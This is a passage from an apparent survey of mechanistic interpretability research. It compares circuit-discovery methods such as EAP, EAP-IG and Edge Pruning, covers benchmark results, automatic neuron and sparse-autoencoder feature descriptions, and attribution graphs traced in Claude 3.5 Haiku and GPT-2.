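EAP's estimates are rough. In a small model that completes Python documentation, its scores accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that it overstated those effects by a factor of about two. Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, evidently because ranking edges takes less accuracy than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, and then ACDC on the rest.

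EAP fails when the score is the KL divergence from the intact model. On the clean prompt, that divergence is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero and every edge looks irrelevant.

### EAP-IG averages the gradient along a path

Hanna and colleagues fixed this by measuring the gradient at several points between the two prompts. The IG in *EAP-IG* stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input words matter. For an edge from part u to part v, the score is

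estimated effect = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ, summed over the inputs z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) for k = 1 to m

In this formula, z and z′ are the clean and corrupted prompts after the model has turned their tokens into vectors, zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of part u on each, ∂zᵥ refers to the input of part v, and L is the loss, which is the score with its sign reversed. With m = 5, the first step runs the model on an input that is one-fifth Colosseum and four-fifths Louvre. No text corresponds to that blend, but the model can still process the vectors. Since EAP-IG needs a gradient at each of the five steps, it takes about five times as much compute as EAP.

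Suppose that an edge carries the signal "the landmark is the Colosseum", with strength 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the score for "Rome" equals the strength of the signal up to 2 and stays at 2 beyond that, because by then the model is already sure. (The numbers are invented.)

- **True effect.** Patching takes the signal from 3 to 0 and the score from 2 to 0, a change of −2.
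- **EAP.** At strength 3 the score is flat, so the gradient is 0. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the edge drops out of the circuit.
- **EAP-IG.** The five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last two, which averages 0.6. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 0.6 = −1.8.

With more steps the estimate approaches −2.

The choice of method made a large difference on two of the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. One was naming the category that something belongs to, such as "gems" for diamonds. With 2,000 edges, a version of EAP-IG that used the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit, while EAP's was only half as faithful. The other task was continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave too little weight to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG kept. EAP's circuits were useless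 below 1,000 edges, and at 100 and 200 edges nothing was left after the researchers removed the parts that received no input. When both methods used the task's own score, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. Exact patching still beat both on the indirect-object task, where its faithfulness quickly passed 0.8 while theirs levelled off at about 0.6.

### What automation gained

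Conmy and colleagues first checked whether ACDC could find circuits that people had already worked out by hand, though these are an imperfect standard. One of these circuits completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC recovered all five types of component in it, and the earlier study had found all 68 of the edges that ACDC kept. In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, ACDC missed the negative heads when it optimised the logit difference, because those heads lower that score. Its results also depended on its settings. On two small networks with known circuits, it did badly when it replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

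*Edge Pruning*, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learns which edges to keep instead of scoring them one by one. Each edge gets a dial between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted values. Training adjusts all the dials together, keeping the model's predictions close to the original while turning as many dials as possible to 0, and the program then rounds each one to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, with circuits of about 3.4 per cent of the edges and one graphics chip:

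| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Lower divergence is better. Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69, so both ACDC and EAP did worse than chance at this size. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced Edge Pruning, and it leaves out EAP-IG.

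Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt gave an instruction, the circuit had 1,041 edges and answered 79 per cent correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, the circuit had 1,464 edges and answered 87 per cent correctly, compared with 89 per cent for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end graphics chips.

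This is a gain in scale, but nobody has explained the circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues describe one small region, in which an attention head attends from "and" or "or" to the item before it, and a later head attends from the next item back to that operator. They conjecture that the two heads together compute the expression's value, but say that testing this needs further study. A thousand edges is far fewer than four million, but still too many for a person to read.

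### A common benchmark

Until 2025 most new methods came with their own tests, so they were hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, standardised the tasks, corrupted prompts and scores. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and easy and hard sets of school-level science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and a small transformer that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

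MIB's two scores are areas on a plot of faithfulness f against circuit size k, the share of edges kept:

- CPR = ∫ f dk, the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. Zero is best.

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both scores. The workshop BlackboxNLP then ran a competition on the benchmark, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from three teams and eight methods in the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of three versions of EAP with those of a pruning method. Another resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign from one sample to the next. These are some of the CMD scores:

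| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Llama-3.1, colours | Llama-3.1, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Averaged methods (2025 entry) | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
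| Unstable edges dropped (2025 entry) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The averaged methods had the strongest CPR scores, and the entry that dropped unstable edges had especially strong CMD scores. Arad and colleagues conclude there is "no clear winner". Many cells in the results table are empty, and the competition didn't measure running time.

Exact patching did far worse than its approximations, such as EAP, on indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5, though it would be expected to do better. On the transformer with a known circuit, it ranked the edges worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges at once.

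Near-zero CMD scores also need careful interpretation. Half the area that CMD measures comes from circuits with more than 50 per cent of the model's edges, and only a tenth comes from circuits with less than 10 per cent. A method could score 0.03 on GPT-2 small even if its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had 3 per cent of the edges, almost a thousand. CMD is therefore a weak test of circuits small enough to read. EAP can also get a good CMD score on a task where Bhaskar and colleagues found that it did worse than chance.

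Results from 2026 haven't settled which method is best. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP and EAP-IG on three tasks and four model families. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes a search that doesn't need hand-designed corrupted prompts. On GPT-2 XL, which has 2.2 million edges, it did about as well as EAP, with a better logit difference for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* compared its method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve model-task pairs from MIB. MAttr won on CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, which penalises overshooting. Summed over the twelve pairs, 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, out of a perfect 12.

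### Testing what a part represents

MIB's second track comes closer to explanation. A researcher proposes a variable that the model might compute, such as the carried 1 in an addition, and a method has to find where the model stores it. To check a location, the benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites that location with its value from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the location holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

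Among Mueller and colleagues' own methods, distributed alignment search did best. A person specifies a variable, and the method is trained to find directions that behave like it. For the carry variable on Llama-3.1, it produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time averaged over layers, and 65 per cent at the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary activations. In the competition, one team improved on distributed alignment search on several tasks by adding non-linear steps. All of these methods still required a person to guess the variable first. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use.

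### Good methods return different lists

If two methods find *the* circuit for a task, their lists of parts should largely agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) checked this with EAP-IG and *relevance patching*, a variant of EAP that replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. Both methods are credible, and *RelP* (2025), which introduced relevance patching, found that on the indirect-object task it approximated true patching more closely than the plain gradient method did, particularly for MLP layers.

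Li and Subramani ran both methods on six tasks and five models. For each prompt, they selected the 10 per cent of heads and MLP layers with the highest scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the parts selected on at least half the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23, which for two circuits of 20 parts each means about seven or eight in common. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the index was 0.16.

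EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the list of components more than changing the task did. The methods also tend to select different kinds of component. MLP layers made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma-2 models, and EAP-IG relied more on early layers than relevance patching did.

The same method can find different circuits on different runs. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small from 12 random starting points. The circuits were almost equally faithful, but the edge overlap between any two was typically only 0.5 to 0.7 on the same index. They suggest that some edges are vital and others redundant, which fits the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. If several sets of edges can produce the same behavior, a search that rewards faithfulness can stop at any of them. Hanna and colleagues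 argue that a circuit that is complete as well as faithful should be close to unique, but testing completeness takes a lot of computation, and they didn't manage to show it for EAP-IG.

Researchers also can't confirm which list is right. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to get a provably correct circuit for a real language model. Its tests use small transformers trained to follow a program whose circuit is known in advance, and only 8 of its 30 new candidates passed the quality check.

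## How much of a model do automatically described neurons and features cover?

ACDC and its successors start from a behaviour that a researcher has chosen. In cataloguing, a program instead goes through every neuron or feature in a model, and a language model writes a short description of each. The catalogue could in principle cover the whole model, but its actual coverage depends on how many of the descriptions are right and how much of the model's activity the described parts account for.

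### Describing every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which a neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these passages with the neuron's activity marked, and ask for a short description of what activates it.
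3. Give GPT-4 the description and a set of passages without the activity, and ask it to predict the activity at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the predictions are useless.

Suppose the description is "mentions of Roman monuments" and the test text contains these five words (the numbers are invented):

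| Word | Predicted activity | Actual activity |
|---|---|---|
| tourists | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 10 | 9 |
| and | 0 | 0 |
| Forum | 8 | 2 |
| pizza | 0 | 4 |

The correlation is 0.70. The description is only partly correct because it gets the strongest response right but overestimates the response to "Forum" and misses the response to "pizza". Perhaps the neuron responds to things tourists associate with Rome.

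OpenAI released a description and a score for all 307,200 neurons, and reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's, and the technique did worse on larger models.

Even a high score can be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) points out that each score came from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five picked at random. A neuron might respond only to "2000" but be described as responding to "years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the description predicts the neuron's activity correctly on them. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any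 of the five random ones does is about 0.5 per cent, so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers will almost always get a perfect score.

To test for such errors, Huang and colleagues took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6 per cent of the catalogue. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, and they also searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64 per cent of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

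### From neurons to dictionaries

Some of the trouble lies with neurons themselves, since a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no short, accurate description. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It takes the vector of activity at one place in the model and rewrites it as

activity = (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + … + constant + error

Each direction is a feature, and the full set is the dictionary. Training adjusts the directions to reduce the error and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any given token. The dictionary has many more features than the vector has entries. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They also asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features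 averaged 53 and randomly chosen neurons averaged 33.

In 2024 OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet. Autoencoders of this size can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces an open pipeline for labelling them. The pipeline runs the model being studied over 10 million tokens of text, shows Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages for each feature, and asks it to describe the feature.

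They replaced most of the scoring with simpler tests. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and a set of passages, and picks out the passages where the feature is active. For example, one feature's description was about words for movement or change that often indicate a return, so the model should accept "We needed to go back to" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". In *fuzzing*, some words in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether they are the right ones. Fuzzing agreed best with human judgements of the descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for the older method and 0.59 for detection).

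Descriptions based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but missed many of its weaker activations. Descriptions based on passages from the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative. If a catalogue's descriptions are both written and scored using the strongest examples, the scores will not reflect the missed weaker activations. All the passages were 32 tokens long, so Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

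Checking descriptions costs much more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that describing a million features would cost $200. At their prices, scoring those descriptions by detection would cost about $5,900, and the older method, which predicts activity token by token, would cost about $187,000. A smaller project that used their pipeline, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), spent about $5 on describing 540 features and $45 on scoring them, which is far more per feature.

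### The open catalogues of 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, is among the largest open collections. The accompanying technical paper (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features each. Four layers of each model also have residual-stream dictionaries with a million features. The release also includes transcoders, and versions of everything for the chat-tuned models.

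The 27-billion-parameter model has more than 53 layers, so its 256,000-feature dictionaries alone hold over 40 million features. The number of distinct concepts must be much smaller. When McDougall and colleagues combined dictionaries from several layers, they kept picking features that represented roughly the same thing and had to write a procedure to remove the duplicates.

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing the parts, and testing the descriptions. Releasing dictionaries completes only the first step. McDougall and colleagues did test automatic descriptions, using a method like detection, but they present detailed scores only for four layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. Features that are active less often scored slightly better.

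Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts other catalogues. Its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced additions for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, and in June 2026 it announced a way to explore more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The tools are spreading, but Google DeepMind, one of the main teams working on them, says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders.

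### What the coverage figures hide

Researchers use three main measures of how much of a model a dictionary covers, and each can look good even when something important is missing.

*Reconstruction error* is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. If the error is 4 per cent, the dictionary explains 96 per cent of the variance. The measure counts every part of the activity equally, whether or not the model uses it.

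*Recovered loss* takes the model's behaviour into account. Researchers replace the real activity with the dictionary's version and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text (its loss). They then compare the damage with what happens when they set the activity to zero:

recovered loss = 1 − (rise in loss with the dictionary's version) / (rise in loss with zeros)

Three of the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M show how far the measures can diverge:

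| Place in the model | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 83% | 0.01 | 95% |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 99% | 0.11 | 88% |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 96% | 0.58 | 95% |

The first and third dictionaries both recover 95 per cent, but the third raises the loss 58 times as much. A rise of 0.58 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls, on a typical token, to about 56 per cent of what it was. The percentage is high only because the baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which damages the model so badly that almost anything does better. The rise in loss, which McDougall and colleagues also use, is therefore more informative. But it is an average over ordinary text, so a dictionary could miss a rare behaviour completely and barely change the average.

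The part of a model that dictionaries fail to capture can matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues kept the dictionaries' errors in their circuits as separate, unlabelled parts. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits could no longer reproduce much of the model's performance. McDougall and colleagues note that dictionaries also completely miss some features that wider dictionaries find. They list measuring how much this matters as an open problem.

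*Description accuracy* has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't account for how rarely features are active. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages in which the feature was active and 100 in which it wasn't, but they write that a feature is active in fewer than 0.01 per cent of passages in ordinary text. Suppose that a description leads the scorer to accept 90 per cent of the active passages and, wrongly, 10 per cent of the others. Its accuracy on the balanced test is 90 per cent. In 10,000 ordinary passages, though, the scorer would probably accept the one active passage along with about 1,000 inactive ones, so the feature would be inactive in about 999 of every 1,000 passages it accepted.

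Coverage also depends on the choice of text. In a Gemma 2 dictionary with 131,000 features, 15 per cent of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, so the pipeline could not describe them. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1 per cent were never active. McDougall and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

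### Thousands of circuits without a chosen behaviour

All of these catalogues describe parts one at a time. Marks and colleagues tried to catalogue behaviours as well, with a pipeline that needs no human to choose them:

1. Take passages from The Pile, a large collection of text, and keep those where Pythia-70M predicts the next token correctly and with high confidence (a probability above 74 or 90 per cent, depending on the experiment).
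2. Discard passages where the model could have got the answer by copying a pair of tokens from earlier in the text.
3. Record what happens inside the model on each remaining passage, for instance which features are active or how much each one affects the answer.
4. Group passages with similar records into clusters. Each cluster stands for one behaviour.
5. For each cluster, estimate how much setting each feature to zero would lower the probability of the right answer. Keep the features and connections with large effects, and the result is the cluster's circuit.

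The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, and the researchers examined a few of them closely. One cluster consists of passages that continue a numbered series, such as a list of chapters. Its circuit combines features that increment any number or letter with narrower features that recognise, say, a 3 that came after the same word earlier. Another cluster is about predicting the word "to". A closer look at its circuit showed that the model has separate mechanisms for "They were excited to" and "They asked us to", which the clustering had put together, so a cluster doesn't necessarily correspond to one mechanism.

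Most of the numerical checks in the paper are on other circuits. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, using prompts designed by people. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. They also corrected a classifier that had learned to guess people's professions from their gender. After they inspected the 67 features in its circuit by hand and removed 55, its accuracy on balanced data rose from 62 to 88 per cent.

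The paper reports no faithfulness scores for the thousands of automatic circuits, and the circuits on its public website have no labels. It calls evaluating the clusters and circuits "an important open problem". The selection also leaves out everything the model is unsure about or gets wrong. The pipeline shows that a program can produce circuits in bulk for a very small model, but how many of them are accurate is unknown.

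### Descriptions as causal accounts

OpenAI acknowledged that its descriptions leave out a neuron's effects on the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the GPT-4 descriptions indicate what neurons do. If some neurons represent years, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests for unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each task they chose neurons in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, and by how closely the neurons' activity tracked the relevant words.

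Neurons chosen by their descriptions did about as well as random ones, except on numbers, where they did better than random but still far worse than neurons chosen by activity. The results for neurons chosen by activity show that suitable neurons existed but the descriptions didn't identify them. The researchers also found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. This is strong evidence against using that catalogue to decide which neurons to edit, but it applies only to neurons, and features from a sparse autoencoder might do better.

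Paulo and colleagues accept the criticism, and respond that some features are easier to describe by their effects. They found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words to do with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would get 0.5. For such features they propose *intervention scoring*. They strengthen or otherwise alter a feature while the model writes, and measure how much easier it becomes for a second model to guess the feature's description from the resulting text:

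score = average log-probability of the description after reading altered text − the same after reading normal text

The test compares interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model's output easy to describe. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, real features scored higher than those of an untrained dictionary, and real descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, which supports the idea that some features that seem obscure have clear effects.

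Intervention scoring answers part of the objection by showing that altering a feature can have an effect that a short description captures. Huang and colleagues also asked that the feature carry the described information to the answer when the model does a task, which intervention scoring doesn't test. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues cited Huang and colleagues' paper when they listed the robustness of claims about feature interpretability among the open problems for Gemma Scope 2.

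## What do attribution graphs show about a single prompt, and what do they miss?

Feature catalogues describe a model's parts and circuit searches find connections between parts, but neither does both. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a method that partly does both for any given prompt. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others, and the output, on that prompt.

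### How to build a graph

The method relies on a *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder imitates an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using only a few active features. On a given prompt, one feature's direct effect on another is then a simple multiplication. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer* transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
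2. Put the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers.
3. Run the prompt with the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at the values they had in the original model, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections are called *error nodes*.
4. Calculate the edges. An edge's weight is the source feature's strength times the weight of its connection to the target.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the answer.
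6. Group features that do the same job on this prompt into *supernodes*, by hand.
7. Strengthen or suppress a supernode in the original model, and check whether the other supernodes and the answer change as the graph predicts.

As an example of step 4 (with invented numbers), suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 2.0 from "Texas" features, 1.2 from "say a capital" features, 0.5 directly from "Dallas" and 0.3 from error nodes. These inputs add up to 4.0, the feature's activity before its threshold is applied. The 0.3 from error nodes, 7.5 per cent of the total, is unexplained.

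Pruning also has to count indirect influence. The researchers rescale each node's incoming edges, ignoring their signs, so that they sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. The total influence of every node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A holds the direct edges, A² the two-step paths, and so on. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236.

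After step 3, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model. This doesn't show that the transcoder is good, because the error nodes would make up the difference for even a terrible one. Without the error nodes and the fixed attention, a replacement using the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately hard prompts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent.

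The graph's edges are also only hypotheses about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features one at a time, the graph's influence scores ranked the effects on other features fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.72). But when they perturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two models' responses were similar one layer later and then diverged over further layers.

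### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

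The graph contains both a longer route and a shortcut. In the longer route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which together activate "say Austin" features.

The researchers then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital. In the most direct test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

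I find the changed answers more convincing than the changes in other features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their interventions guarantee some of the feature changes, because they hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Neither practice would produce "Sacramento" if the "California" features had nothing to do with California.

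### The same prompt in other models

Other groups soon built their own versions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that makes a graph from a single prompt for models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a graph takes between a few seconds and a minute or two. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (August 2025) that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. For instance, Gemma-2 2B also goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, with shortcuts. They add that the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting".

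Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, and Stanford got a similar result without a transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but its comparison set weakly active neurons to zero, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues is not a fair test of ordinary neurons. Earlier studies had also often measured the MLP layer's output instead of the activity of the neurons inside it, and measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. When the researchers also used relevance patching, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

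For the Dallas question, an automatic search in the chat version of that model returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups in Haiku. Their choices partly explain the match, since they selected neurons that were readable and knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. The labels are also approximate, and one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston. But steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their supposed roles. Across 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

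Using the model's own neurons removes the need to train a transcoder and avoids the error nodes that come with one. But the researchers say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their edge calculations also hold attention fixed.

### The investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues carried out ten investigations, on topics that also include refusals, a jailbreak and whether the model's written reasoning matches its internal steps. These are three of them:

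| Task | What the graph suggested | What an intervention did |
|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese | Shared features represent "small" and "opposite", and separate ones track the language | Swapping in "synonym" features from an English prompt produced a synonym in each language |
| Choose one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about | The symptoms activate "preeclampsia" features, although the prompt never names the condition | Suppressing those features changed the answer from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis |
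| Say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays | "Can't answer" features are on by default, and familiar names switch them off | Activating "known answer" features made the model name a sport |

The third result suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he hadn't written. His name had weakly activated several "known answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

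Some interventions didn't work as expected. Activating "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse to answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Many other interventions worked only at strengths well above normal; the "synonym" swap, for example, needed six times the features' usual activity. Lindsey and colleagues take these results as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

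The researchers also say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes that capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The quarter is their rough impression, not a measured rate, but it indicates that the method does not explain every prompt.

### Where the graphs fail

The largest gap in attribution graphs is that they trace the information attention heads move but don't show why the heads attended where they did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to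 the "B" beside the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. By the same logic, a graph of the Mary and John prompt would miss most of what Wang and colleagues worked out by hand, since most of that circuit consists of heads that affect where other heads attend.

Error nodes can make it impossible to trace a behavior to its cause. In the graph for a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't determine what had triggered the model's refusal.

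Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature's inactivity explains the model's output. The model answers the question about Michael Jordan because its "can't answer" features are off or nearly off. The researchers found this by comparing that prompt with the one about Michael Batkin, so they already had to suspect that the difference between the names mattered.

The replacement model may use a different mechanism from the original. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other through several layers, while the cross-layer version collapsed this into a single early step. The cross-layer graph is shorter, but it is wrong if these features do reinforce each other over several layers in the original model.

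Finally, people have to read the graphs. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues grouped into "supernodes" by hand because they found no automatic method that could replace this step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has since used a language model to do the grouping, but only on a limited set of tasks.

### Greater-than in GPT-2, studied twice

One of the hand-found circuits that ACDC recovered in GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien worked out part of this circuit in 2023, using statistics from many prompts. They found MLP neurons that together raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of earlier ones. The neurons' effects shift with the starting year, as they must if the model is comparing the two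 years.

For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model. It built an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt alone, took the most influential features, and measured how each affected the scores for every possible starting year.

Some features resembled the 2023 neurons, and they emerged without the laborious experiments of the original study. Others looked quite different:

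- One of the most influential features favours numbers above 60 almost regardless of the starting year. It would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790.
- Another responds only to starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only to 11.
- One promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text it is also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".
- One favours small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task needs.

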